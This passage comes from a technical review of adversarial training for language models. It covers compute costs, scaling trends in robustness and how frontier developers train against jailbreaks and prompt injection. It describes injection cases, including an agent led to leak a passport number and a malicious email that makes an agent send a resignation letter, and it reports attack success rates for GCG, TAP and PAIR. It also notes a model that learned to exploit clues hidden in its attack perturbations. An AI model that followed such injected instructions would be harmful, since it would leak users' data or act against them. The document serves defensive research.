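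ALUM perturbs the embeddings with a single PGD step. The attack looks for the perturbation that most changes the model's own prediction, without reference to the correct answer:

loss = L(f(x), y) + α · max over δ of L(f(x + δ), f(x))

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for the unaltered text, y is the missing word, and α, set to 10, is the weight on the adversarial part. Liu and colleagues preferred this to an attack on the correct answer because several words can often fill the same gap.

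They trained for 500,000 ordinary steps and then 500,000 adversarial steps. They also trained an ordinary BERT for 1.6 million steps, so that it would take about as long as the adversarial run. The table shows scores on question answering (SQuAD 1.1), judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and two tests designed to be hard for language models (ANLI and HellaSwag).

| Test | BERT, 1 million steps | BERT, 1.6 million steps | ALUM |
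|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 88.5 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
| MNLI | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.8 |
| ANLI | 47.4 | 47.8 | 50.1 |
| HellaSwag | 39.5 | 40.3 | 44.0 |

Adversarial pretraining improved scores even on the ordinary tests, whereas it usually lowers accuracy in image networks. The size of the perturbation may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues let each number in an embedding change by at most 0.00001. Typical entries in BERT's embeddings are a few hundredths, so this is a change of less than 0.1%, compared with 5% to 7.5% of the average embedding length in CAT. Such a small attack may smooth the model's predictions without forcing its features to change much. Liu and colleagues didn't examine the features, and they tested robustness with difficult questions, not gradient attacks.

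Training took 10 days on 16 V100s, or 3,840 GPU-hours. Liu and colleagues say an adversarial step takes about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary one, but the comparison run suggests 2.2 times, if 500,000 adversarial steps take as long as 1.1 million ordinary ones. They also report two extra forward passes and one extra backward pass per step, which would multiply the compute by a similar factor, 2 to 2.33, depending on whether the extra backward pass has to compute gradients for the weights.

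They also continued the pretraining of RoBERTa, a stronger encoder, for 100,000 adversarial steps. This took 7 days on 32 GPUs, or 5,376 GPU-hours. The larger version's score on MNLI rose from 90.2 to 90.9, while the same amount of additional standard training made almost no difference.

Gan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning*, applied adversarial pretraining to models that combine images and text. They again perturbed embeddings, and they reduced the compute with "free" adversarial training, in which one backward pass supplies the gradients for both the attack and the weight update. They repeated each batch several times, improving the perturbation and updating the weights each time. If the total number of updates stays the same, this takes about as much compute as ordinary training, but with ten repeats per batch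 the model trains on only a tenth as many distinct examples.

### Generative models

Researchers have done much less adversarial pretraining on generative models. Liu and colleagues cite one earlier case, from 2019, in which Wang, Gong and Liu used an LSTM, a type of network that transformers have since largely replaced. Four years after ALUM, the survey *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024) still listed adversarial training during pretraining as a direction for future research.

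*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) compares adversarial pretraining with adversarial fine-tuning, but on linear regression problems instead of language. One set of transformers trained on attacked examples for 500,000 steps from the start. Another trained normally for 500,000 steps and then on attacked examples for 100,000. The two were about equally robust, so the extra compute for adversarial pretraining had little benefit. This casts doubt on whether robustness requires attacks from the first step. It doesn't show whether a model's features depend on when the attacks start, because equally robust models can still represent their inputs differently.

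The closest attempt with a generative language model failed. Before turning to a pretrained GPT-2, Elimadi tried to train ordinary and adversarial versions from scratch on 9.9 billion tokens of web text. The ordinary version did not learn the indirect object task, so there was no circuit to measure. It chose the right name only 55.4% of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 99.7% for the published GPT-2.

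The adversarial version was trained against a one-step PGD attack and had a more serious problem. Its loss was 1.20 under that attack but 24.70 under a ten-step attack. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8. The loss of 1.20 is also suspiciously low, since models of this size usually have a loss of around 3 on unaltered web text. The attack uses the correct next token to compute its gradient, so the perturbation can contain clues about that token, and the model had probably learned to use them.

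Using one PGD step would keep the compute for a larger experiment lowest. Xhonneux and colleagues got good results from one-step training, but they only fine-tuned a pretrained model for a short time and tested it only against GCG. Pretraining gives a model far longer to learn to exploit a weak attack.

Results from image networks are another reason to use several steps. When Gorton and Lewis attacked images with a single gradient step, the number of active features in the last stage of ResNet-18 rose only from 126 to 128. A PGD attack, which takes several steps, raised it to 351. A one-step attack may therefore be too weak for training meant to penalise overlapping features deep in a network. One-step attacks worked in the toy networks, but those have only one hidden layer, so interference can't build up from layer to layer.

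### The compute for one run

The missing experiment is to train a generative language model against embedding attacks from the first step, long enough for it to learn the usual abilities, and then measure its features. The table gives GPU-hours for one run on 300 billion tokens at two model sizes. It assumes each GPU performs 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed. The multipliers come from the formula in the opening section.

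| Training | Multiplier | 160 million parameters | 1.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 200 | 1,750 |
| One PGD step | 1.67 | 333 | 2,917 |
| Ten PGD steps | 7.67 | 1,533 | 13,417 |

The ordinary run for the larger model takes 6 × 1.4 billion × 300 billion, or about 2.5 × 10²¹, operations. At the assumed speed, that is 6.3 million seconds on one GPU.

The multipliers assume that the model trains only on attacked text. Elimadi trained on both the original and the attacked version of every example. With ten PGD steps, this raises the multiplier to 8.67 and the two figures to 1,733 and 15,167 GPU-hours. Attacking only half the examples would instead lower the multiplier to 4.33.

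The assumed speed may be optimistic. BERT has about 110 million parameters, and Liu and colleagues' run covered at most 131 billion tokens. By their count of passes, each V100 performed at most about 10 trillion operations per second, roughly 8% of its peak. Software for training transformers has improved a lot since 2020, but large GPUs still tend to run inefficiently when training small models. At 8% of peak speed, every figure in the table would be five times as high.

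### The full experiment

A single adversarial model isn't enough, because any disturbance to the embeddings might change the features, whether or not it is an attack. A useful design would include:

- an ordinary model, trained on the same text in the same order
- models trained with random noise of the same size as the attacks, which take about as much compute as ordinary training because they need no search
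- three attack sizes, since a small attack may do nothing and a large one may stop the model from learning language
- a version that starts from the halfway point of an ordinary run and trains against attacks from then on
- three random seeds for each version

The version in which attacks start halfway through training tests whether their timing matters. If it learned the same features as the models attacked from the beginning, researchers could save compute by starting the attacks late, as Liu and colleagues did.

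| Version | Runs | GPU-hours, 160 million parameters | GPU-hours, 1.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 600 | 5,250 |
| Random noise, three sizes | 9 | 1,800 | 15,750 |
| Ten PGD steps, three sizes | 9 | 13,800 | 120,750 |
| Ten PGD steps from the halfway point, one size | 3 | 2,300 | 20,125 |
| Sparse autoencoders, three per model | 72 | 3 | 26 |
| Total | | about 18,500 | about 161,900 |

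The sparse autoencoders add little to the total. Elimadi trained each one on the activations for 300 million tokens, a thousandth of the pretraining text assumed here. With 12,288 features and a model width of 768, an autoencoder has about 19 million parameters and takes about 85 seconds to train at the assumed speed. Running the 160-million-parameter model to produce the activations takes another four minutes. For the larger model, producing the activations would take 35 minutes, and training an autoencoder with the same ratio of features to width would then take about 10 minutes.

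Reading the activations from disk will probably take longer than the arithmetic. Elimadi stored them at 2 bytes per number, or about 460 GB for each model. The larger model would need 1.2 TB. Even if the autoencoders took ten times as long as estimated, they would account for less than 2% of the total. Researchers could therefore measure several layers without adding much to the total, and the ResNet-18 results suggest they should.

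Testing also takes much less compute than in the jailbreak studies. The purpose is to compare features, so researchers only need to confirm that each model resists a gradient attack stronger than the one used in training. A ten-step attack on 100 million tokens, the amount Elimadi set aside for this test, takes about half a GPU-hour for the smaller model. The test is still worth running because adversarially trained models can fail it. Elimadi required the losses under one-step and ten-step attacks to be within 0.1 of each other, and two of the six adversarially trained versions of GPT-2 failed even though they had been trained against ten-step attacks.

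Researchers could make one more comparison without extra training. They could save copies of the ordinary model throughout its training and compare each adversarial model with the copy that predicts ordinary text equally well. If the two had equally clear features, the attacks would have had no special effect on clarity. This comparison would address the problem Elimadi had with the task about years, where scores fell steadily from 0.67 for the ordinary model to 0.44 for the most robust one.

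### Who could afford it

The smallest informative version would train three models with 160 million parameters each: one ordinarily, one with noise and one against ten-step attacks. It would take about 1,930 GPU-hours, almost the same as the minimum that Xhonneux and colleagues report for their fine-tuning study, although their GPUs were older and slower. A university group with eight suitable GPUs could finish it in ten days, but with only one seed and one attack size, it would be more of a pilot than a test.

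The full design at 160 million parameters would take 64 GPUs about 12 days. At an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $46,000, which a well-funded academic group or non-profit laboratory could afford. Research groups already run experiments with this structure. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) describes pretraining a 160-million-parameter Pythia model repeatedly, with several seeds and levels of noise in the text, and then training a 1-billion-parameter model to check whether the result holds at that size.

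Following that pattern, a group could run the full design on the small model and only the essential comparisons on the large one. Training the ordinary, noise and ten-step versions at 1.4 billion parameters, with two seeds each, would take about 33,800 GPU-hours, or $85,000 at the same price. The full design at that size would cost about $405,000, which is a small expense for a company that trains frontier models but more than most academic groups could spend on one experiment.

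Training on less text is the simplest way to save compute. With 30 billion tokens instead of 300 billion, the full design for the small model would take about 1,850 GPU-hours. But the models might not learn enough to be worth studying, as happened to Elimadi with 9.9 billion tokens. A sparse autoencoder can still measure the features of a poorly trained model, but a circuit analysis needs a model that can do the task being analyzed.

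### What the budget leaves out

These figures all assume continuous attacks. If R2D2's five-step GCG search ran on every training example, the multiplier would be about 859, and a single training run of a 160-million-parameter model would take about 172,000 GPU-hours without caching. That is more than the entire design for the larger model would take. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether training against text attacks affects features differently from training against continuous attacks.

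Training from scratch would also produce base models, which only continue text. The further training that turns a base model into a chat model could change the features again or add new ones, such as the direction for refusal. To test this, researchers would have to fine-tune the ordinary and adversarial models in the same way and measure both again. The fine-tuning would add little compute, but a 160-million-parameter model may be too weak to learn to follow instructions or refuse requests reliably.

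The budget also doesn't cover testing whether people find the features easier to understand. For that, researchers would need people, or another language model, to describe a sample of features from each version without knowing which version they came from, and would then test how well the descriptions predict when the features are active. Elimadi also used a measure that doesn't depend on a sparse autoencoder, which is how quickly the variation in a model's activations falls off from the strongest direction to the weakest. This measure, too, pointed to simpler representations in the more robust models, so the result probably isn't an artefact of the autoencoders.

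## Whether results from small models hold for frontier models

An experiment on models with 160 million or 1.4 billion parameters would show how attacks affect features at those sizes, but the results may not hold for a frontier model, one of the largest and most capable of its time. The same uncertainty applies to the compute ratios and the robustness results, but the evidence for each is different. Compute ratios follow from arithmetic, and researchers have measured robustness across a thousandfold range of model sizes, but they have measured features in only a few models.

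Results from small models may hold for frontier models because language models often change predictably with size. Kaplan and colleagues showed that a model's loss on ordinary text falls smoothly as a power of its size, data and compute, so developers can predict the loss of a large training run from a series of small ones. If robustness is as regular, a trend across ten small models could predict a frontier model's robustness better than one result from a mid-sized model. But a trend can bend or reverse outside the range researchers measured, and frontier models also differ from small ones in how developers train them and what people use them for.

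### Adversarial training at many sizes

The broadest test of such a trend is *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, in which Howe, McKenzie and colleagues trained classifiers against GCG. They used ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, counted after replacing the word-prediction layer with a classification layer. They also used models from the newer Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. The tasks included detecting spam, judging film reviews, comparing passwords, and choosing the more harmless of two conversations.

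They trained in rounds, using the procedure that He and colleagues later adopted as their version of R2D2. Each round added 200 new GCG attacks to the pool and then trained the model on 1,000 examples. At most 800 of these were attacks from the pool, mainly recent ones and those with a high loss, and the rest were unaltered examples.

GCG again tested 128 candidates per step on a 10-token suffix, but the number of steps per attack rose from 8 to 64 over the run because weak attacks rarely worked on the later, more robust models. At an average of 36 steps, the 200 attacks in a round take about 1.87 million NT without caching, while training on 1,000 examples takes 6,000 NT. The attacks therefore account for more than 99% of the compute. Howe and colleagues ran 60 rounds on the smallest Pythia model but only 5 on the largest.

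Adversarial training worked at every model size. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds than smaller ones to become equally robust, but more total compute. The largest Pythia model takes about 1,500 times as much compute per round as the smallest, so to be equally efficient it would have to become as robust in about 1/1,500 as many rounds.

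For a frontier developer, who has already paid for a very large pretraining run, it may be more useful to measure adversarial training as a share of pretraining compute than in absolute terms. The Pythia models all saw the same 300 billion tokens, so their pretraining compute grows in proportion to their size. Howe and colleagues compared models after adversarial training that took 0.001% of their pretraining compute, and the larger models were harder to attack in both families. In the Pythia models trained to detect spam, this training reduced the success rate of an attack using a millionth of the pretraining compute from about half to less than 10%.

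The finding that larger models need fewer rounds is less certain. Where larger models started out more robust, they kept that lead but didn't extend it, so they may have needed fewer rounds partly because they needed less improvement. The schedule also favoured them. In the third round, the largest Pythia model trained on attacks of about 42 steps, while the smallest trained on attacks of about 11 steps because its schedule was spread over 60 rounds. Comparing the models at the same attack strength in each round would show how much of the difference comes from size.

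### Protection against other attacks

Larger models were better at resisting an attack placed in a new position. Howe and colleagues trained models against GCG suffixes, then inserted the attack tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end. On the spam task, large Pythia models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. The Qwen results depended on the task. A 0.5-billion-parameter model's robustness carried over to the new position on spam but not on the harder harmlessness task.

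None of the models, whatever their size, reliably resisted attack tokens placed at the start of the text. Howe and colleagues ran this test with only one random seed because caching does little to speed up such attacks, so they take much longer.

Changing the search method mattered less than moving the attack. Training on GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack that builds a suffix one token at a time. But training on random suffixes protected small models against GCG better than it protected large ones. Howe and colleagues suspect that simple strategies can bring a small model's attack success rate down from nearly 100%, whereas a large model needs stronger attacks to learn from. The benefit of adversarial training therefore shrank with model size in the random-suffix test but grew in the moved-attack test, so the trend a researcher found would have depended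 on which of the two they ran.

### Whether extra compute helps attackers or defenders more

Attackers can also use more compute, so Howe and colleagues calculated how much an attacker would need to succeed 2% of the time after different amounts of adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the results roughly follow a line with slope s:

A = c · D^s

Here A is the attacker's compute for one example, D is the defender's compute for the whole adversarial training run, and c is a constant for each model. At a slope of 1, an attacker would have to double A to keep the same success rate when the defender doubled D. The measured slopes were below 1 at every model size, so a smaller increase in A would be enough. With a slope of 0.5, for example, doubling D would raise A by only 41%, and the defender would have to quadruple D to double A. The slopes were even lower when the attack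 differed from the one used in training.

Attackers had less of an advantage against larger models. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could take more compute than defending it.

Part of this shift happens automatically when A and D are measured in operations. Suppose a model becomes m times larger but needs the same number of training rounds and attack steps. Both A and D then grow by a factor of m, and the line becomes

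A = m^(1−s) · c · D^s

With a slope of 0.5, the line for a model ten times larger would be about 3.2 times higher, even though the model is harder to attack only because each step takes more compute. The extra compute is still a real burden for the attacker, but it is weak evidence about whether the model itself has become more robust. Howe and colleagues also plot both quantities as shares of pretraining compute, which removes this effect for Pythia.

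### The limits of this trend

The trend is least certain for the largest models, which matter most for extrapolation. These models had the fewest rounds of adversarial training. A bug also made the code undercount some of the attack compute for the 11.6-billion-parameter model, and Howe and colleagues scaled the figures to correct for it. Frontier developers rarely publish model sizes, so it is also unclear how far the trend would have to extend to reach their models.

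The tasks differ greatly from what frontier models do. Howe and colleagues used adversarial training only on classifiers that give one of two answers. A frontier model can write any text, and as an agent it may take hundreds of actions while reading web pages and emails that an attacker controls. The attacks in the study added short suffixes without rewriting the request or changing over a conversation.

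Howe and colleagues chose classifiers because a very small model can detect spam almost as well as a large one. This let them compare robustness over three orders of magnitude of model size without also measuring a difference in ability. This comparison would be much harder on open-ended tasks that the smallest models can't do.

### Model size without adversarial training

Model size alone is a poor predictor of robustness. Howe and colleagues found that, before adversarial training, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model on film reviews and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference when the task was comparing the lengths of two words.

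Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and robustness within families of chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Robustness varied much more between families, which suggests that training methods and data matter more than size.

A smaller comparison gives weak evidence on the same question. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) sent 250 harmful prompts to each of seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models tended to comply less often, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success (p = 0.12). With only seven models, a correlation must be stronger than about ±0.79 to be significant at the 0.05 level. The data are compatible with no relationship or with a fairly strong one.

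The ranking of models also depended on how Niloy and Rahaman counted success. A judge model rated 18.4% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies as at least partly harmful. A set of rules gave 40.8%, partly because the rules missed refusals written with curly apostrophes. Niloy and Rahaman have not yet checked the judge model against human ratings.

Measuring the compute an attack needs gives different results from measuring its success rate. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked three sizes of Qwen2.5 and measured how much compute GCG needed to succeed on half of the harmful requests. They also recorded each attack's success rate within ten steps.

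| Model | Compute for 50% success with GCG, trillions of operations | GCG | PAIR | Jailbreak templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 73% | 97% | 94% |

GCG needed 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest. The largest model has 14 times as many parameters, so each step takes about 14 times as much compute, and the attack needed only about 1.4 times as many steps. Against PAIR and templates, the larger models were barely more robust.

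Training made more difference than size in the same study. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested four successive versions of Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model. Ten steps of GCG succeeded on 100% of requests with the base model, 31% after supervised fine-tuning, 52% after preference training, and 54% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Robustness differed more among these versions than among the three Qwen models. A trend across sizes is meaningful only if the training stays the same, and open research models and frontier products are trained differently.

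### Diminishing returns in image models

Researchers have studied adversarial training at scale for longer in image models, where the results are discouraging. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They varied the size of the network, the number of attack steps, the training loss and the amount of data, using more than 10,000 GPU-hours in total. They then fitted a curve to the best accuracy under attack at each level of compute:

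accuracy = C · compute^0.01

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times as much compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023. A network that classified 60% of attacked images correctly would improve to about 61.4%. Reaching 71%, roughly the best published result at the time, would take about 20 million times as much compute. That figure is only illustrative, because the exponent is rounded to one digit and the experiments covered only a hundredfold range of compute.

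The curve describes what more compute achieves with the methods and data that Debenedetti and colleagues tested. When they trained a separate model to predict robustness from the settings, the most useful settings were whether synthetic images were used, the training loss and the size of the network. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly reports that more compute on a fixed set of images didn't produce the gains that came with more images, and that those gains continued as the researchers added up to a million generated images.

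Better data don't remove the limit either. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) accounts for the quality of generated images and still predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. It estimates that matching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, even with unlimited data. Some of the answers counted as errors may not be mistakes, since in a small human study about 10% of the attacked images no longer fitted their original label.

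These results show that steady early improvement can become very slow, and that a trend attributed to compute may instead reflect the supply of training data. They don't give an exponent for language models, which use different data and face different attacks. Data supply could also limit jailbreak training, where a larger model trained on the same few harmful requests might gain little from the extra compute. Howe and colleagues' classifiers kept improving over the range tested, but those classifiers also trained on newly generated attacks in every round.

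### How frontier developers train against attacks

The frontier developers that describe their adversarial training mostly report training on generated text to resist prompt injection. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed account and explains how the company prepared data for Gemini 2.5.

Gemini's developers wrote varied conversations in which the model uses tools and has access to private information. They then used three automated search methods, including TAP, to find injections that made the model leak that information. Another language model used the successful injections as examples to produce many thousands more. For each successful injection, the developers generated a safe reply by adding a warning to the prompt, and a separate classifier removed replies that still followed the injection.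 They trained Gemini on the resulting examples through supervised fine-tuning and also through reinforcement learning, which needs no prepared replies.

This is adversarial training only in a loose sense. Shi and colleagues use the term for any method that trains on adversarial data, with or without an inner loop. Gemini's fine-tuning data stayed fixed as the weights changed. Shi and colleagues don't describe the reinforcement learning in enough detail to tell whether it included a fresh search for attacks.

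The table gives attack success rates for leaking a passport number. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Actor-critic is a search in which a language model revises the injection using estimated scores, and beam search looks for strings of random tokens.

| Tool and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
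| Email, beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average reduction was 47 percentage points. But Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in much more than this training, so we can't tell from the table how much of the change the adversarial data caused. Shi and colleagues think the newer model's greater capability may even have made it easier to attack with fluent text. Since early 2024, they had seen successive versions of Gemini become far more capable without a similar improvement in robustness, and models that follow instructions better were sometimes easier to attack.

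The test also shows how easily a developer could overestimate robustness by reusing old attacks. When Shi and colleagues tried injections optimised against Gemini 2.0 on Gemini 2.5, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. New attacks on Gemini 2.5 succeeded much more often.

OpenAI's published method is closer to an inner loop. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes training a language model with reinforcement learning to attack OpenAI's browser agent. The attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator shows how the agent would respond, including its reasoning. The attacker can revise the injection and try again several times before choosing a final version. OpenAI trains updated versions of the agent against this attacker, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed.

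OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because the harm may come only after a long series of actions. In one example, the agent reads a malicious email while writing an out-of-office reply and sends a resignation letter instead. GCG usually targets the first few words of a reply, which poorly predict whether an agent will carry out such a task. OpenAI doesn't report how much compute this training takes, or attack success rates before and after it.

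Anthropic also describes training Claude Opus 4.5 with reinforcement learning, placing prompt injections in simulated web content and rewarding the model for recognising them and refusing to comply. With 100 attempts per test environment, an internal attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 without added safeguards, compared with 13.8% against Sonnet 4.5 and 12.0% against Haiku 4.5. Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller models, so the ranking doesn't follow size. Added safeguards, such as classifiers that scan web content, reduced the rate for Opus 4.5 to 1.4%.

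Robustness differs widely between developers' later models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5. The rates were 30.4% and 43.9% for Terra and Luna, the two less capable versions of GPT-5.6. Robustness rose with capability among OpenAI's models, but the gap between Sol and Opus 5 shows that capability alone doesn't predict it.

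Anthropic also reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. With only 129 scenarios, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 3%. None of these scores isolates the effect of adversarial training, because the models differ in many other ways.

### Whether the compute ratios carry over

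The compute ratios between methods should hold for larger models because the number of parameters cancels out. A ten-step CAT update on an attacked example should therefore take about 8 times the compute of an ordinary full step in a frontier model, as it does in a model with 1 billion parameters. The ratio would change if larger models needed more search steps, and researchers can measure separately whether they do.

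A short continuous fine-tune would also remain a tiny share of a larger model's total compute. A CAT run attacks about 6,240 examples of up to 256 tokens each, which takes at most 77 million operations per parameter. Howe and colleagues estimate that the larger Qwen2.5 models were pretrained on 10.5 trillion tokens, which takes 63 trillion operations per parameter. The attacked examples add about 0.0001% to that pretraining compute, regardless of model size.

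However, the ratios carry over only for the same method, and frontier developers seem to use different methods. In Shi and colleagues' tests, TAP needed 2,160 queries to produce an injection against Gemini 2.5. If a query processes about as many tokens as a training example, the model under attack uses 4,320NT, not much less than the 5,140NT search in R2D2. But Shi and colleagues looked for injections that work in many conversations, and reusing one injection in 1,000 training examples would add only 4.3NT to each, less than the 6NT of the ordinary training step.

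Reinforcement learning also changes the baseline, because an ordinary training episode already includes generating a response, at about 2NT, and training on it, at about 6NT. Placing a stored injection in the simulated web page adds almost no compute, but searching for a new one adds more. If an attacker model of the same size makes ten attempts and the program uses the best injection in eight episodes, the search takes 40NT and the episodes take 64NT, a compute multiplier of about 1.6. This is only an example, since developers don't publish the real numbers, but it shows why one can't estimate a frontier laboratory's compute use from the multiplier in a GCG study.

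### Whether the robustness results carry over

General patterns in robustness appear to carry over from small models to frontier models better than exact figures do. In both small models and Gemini, training on attacks helped most against attacks that search for odd strings of tokens and less against attacks written in fluent text. TAP remained the most successful attack on both the R2D2 model and Gemini 2.5. This agreement is only suggestive, because Shi and colleagues used TAP to generate training data and R2D2's developers didn't. In both cases, tests with old or familiar attacks overestimated robustness.

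The loss of general ability seems to depend more on the training method than on model size. R2D2, CAT and LAT all lowered scores on at least some tests, but Shi and colleagues report no noticeable loss in Gemini and kept the adversarial data in its training mixture. Size could be one reason, since a larger model may have more capacity to learn to resist attacks while keeping its general ability. An equally possible reason is that the safe replies stayed close to the model's usual style and were a small part of a much larger training mixture. SecPO also left average ability almost unchanged in an 8-billion-parameter model, so avoiding the loss doesn't require a frontier-sized model.

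No small-scale study supports a numerical forecast for a frontier model. Howe and colleagues found that larger classifiers can benefit from adversarial training and sometimes generalise better to attacks that differ from those used in training. It is reasonable to expect adversarial training to keep working in larger models, but not to extrapolate from spam classifiers to the success rate of prompt injections against a browser agent.

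### Whether effects on features carry over

We have much less evidence for extrapolating the effects on features. Elimadi measured them in one size of GPT-2, and Abbas and colleagues examined one behaviour in one size of Llama 2. No published study seems to have compared features across adversarially trained language models of different sizes, so it is unclear whether the effects grow, shrink or disappear as models get larger.

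Even the direction of the effect in a frontier model is uncertain, because in image classifiers the effect depended on how much spare capacity the network had. A larger language model has more capacity, but it also learns more from its training text, so its size doesn't show whether it has spare capacity. Elimadi's result in GPT-2 Small is compatible with a larger effect in a frontier model, no effect, or the opposite effect.

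The difference in training methods matters more for interpretability than for robustness. The argument from toy models concerns small changes to vectors, whereas frontier developers train models on text attacks to teach them which instructions to ignore. A model could learn this by adding a few features that recognise suspicious instructions, without changing how its other features overlap. If a frontier model trained this way had no clearer features than before, that would be little evidence about the effect of continuous attacks. Nor would finding clearer features in a small CAT model show that existing frontier models have become easier to interpret.

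Researchers could take a first measurement of how the effect changes with model size by using the existing GPT-2 models, without pretraining anything. GPT-2 comes in four sizes, with about 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Repeating Elimadi's adversarial training on 1 billion tokens at every size would take about 325 A100-hours at 40% of peak speed, and ordinary training for comparison would add about 37. These figures cover one perturbation size and one run of each model, and exclude the sparse autoencoders. The perturbation would have to be equally hard to resist at each size, since a fixed value of ε could be a weak attack on one model and a strong one on another. With several seeds, the results would show whether the difference in features between ordinary and adversarial training changes steadily over a twelvefold range of model size.
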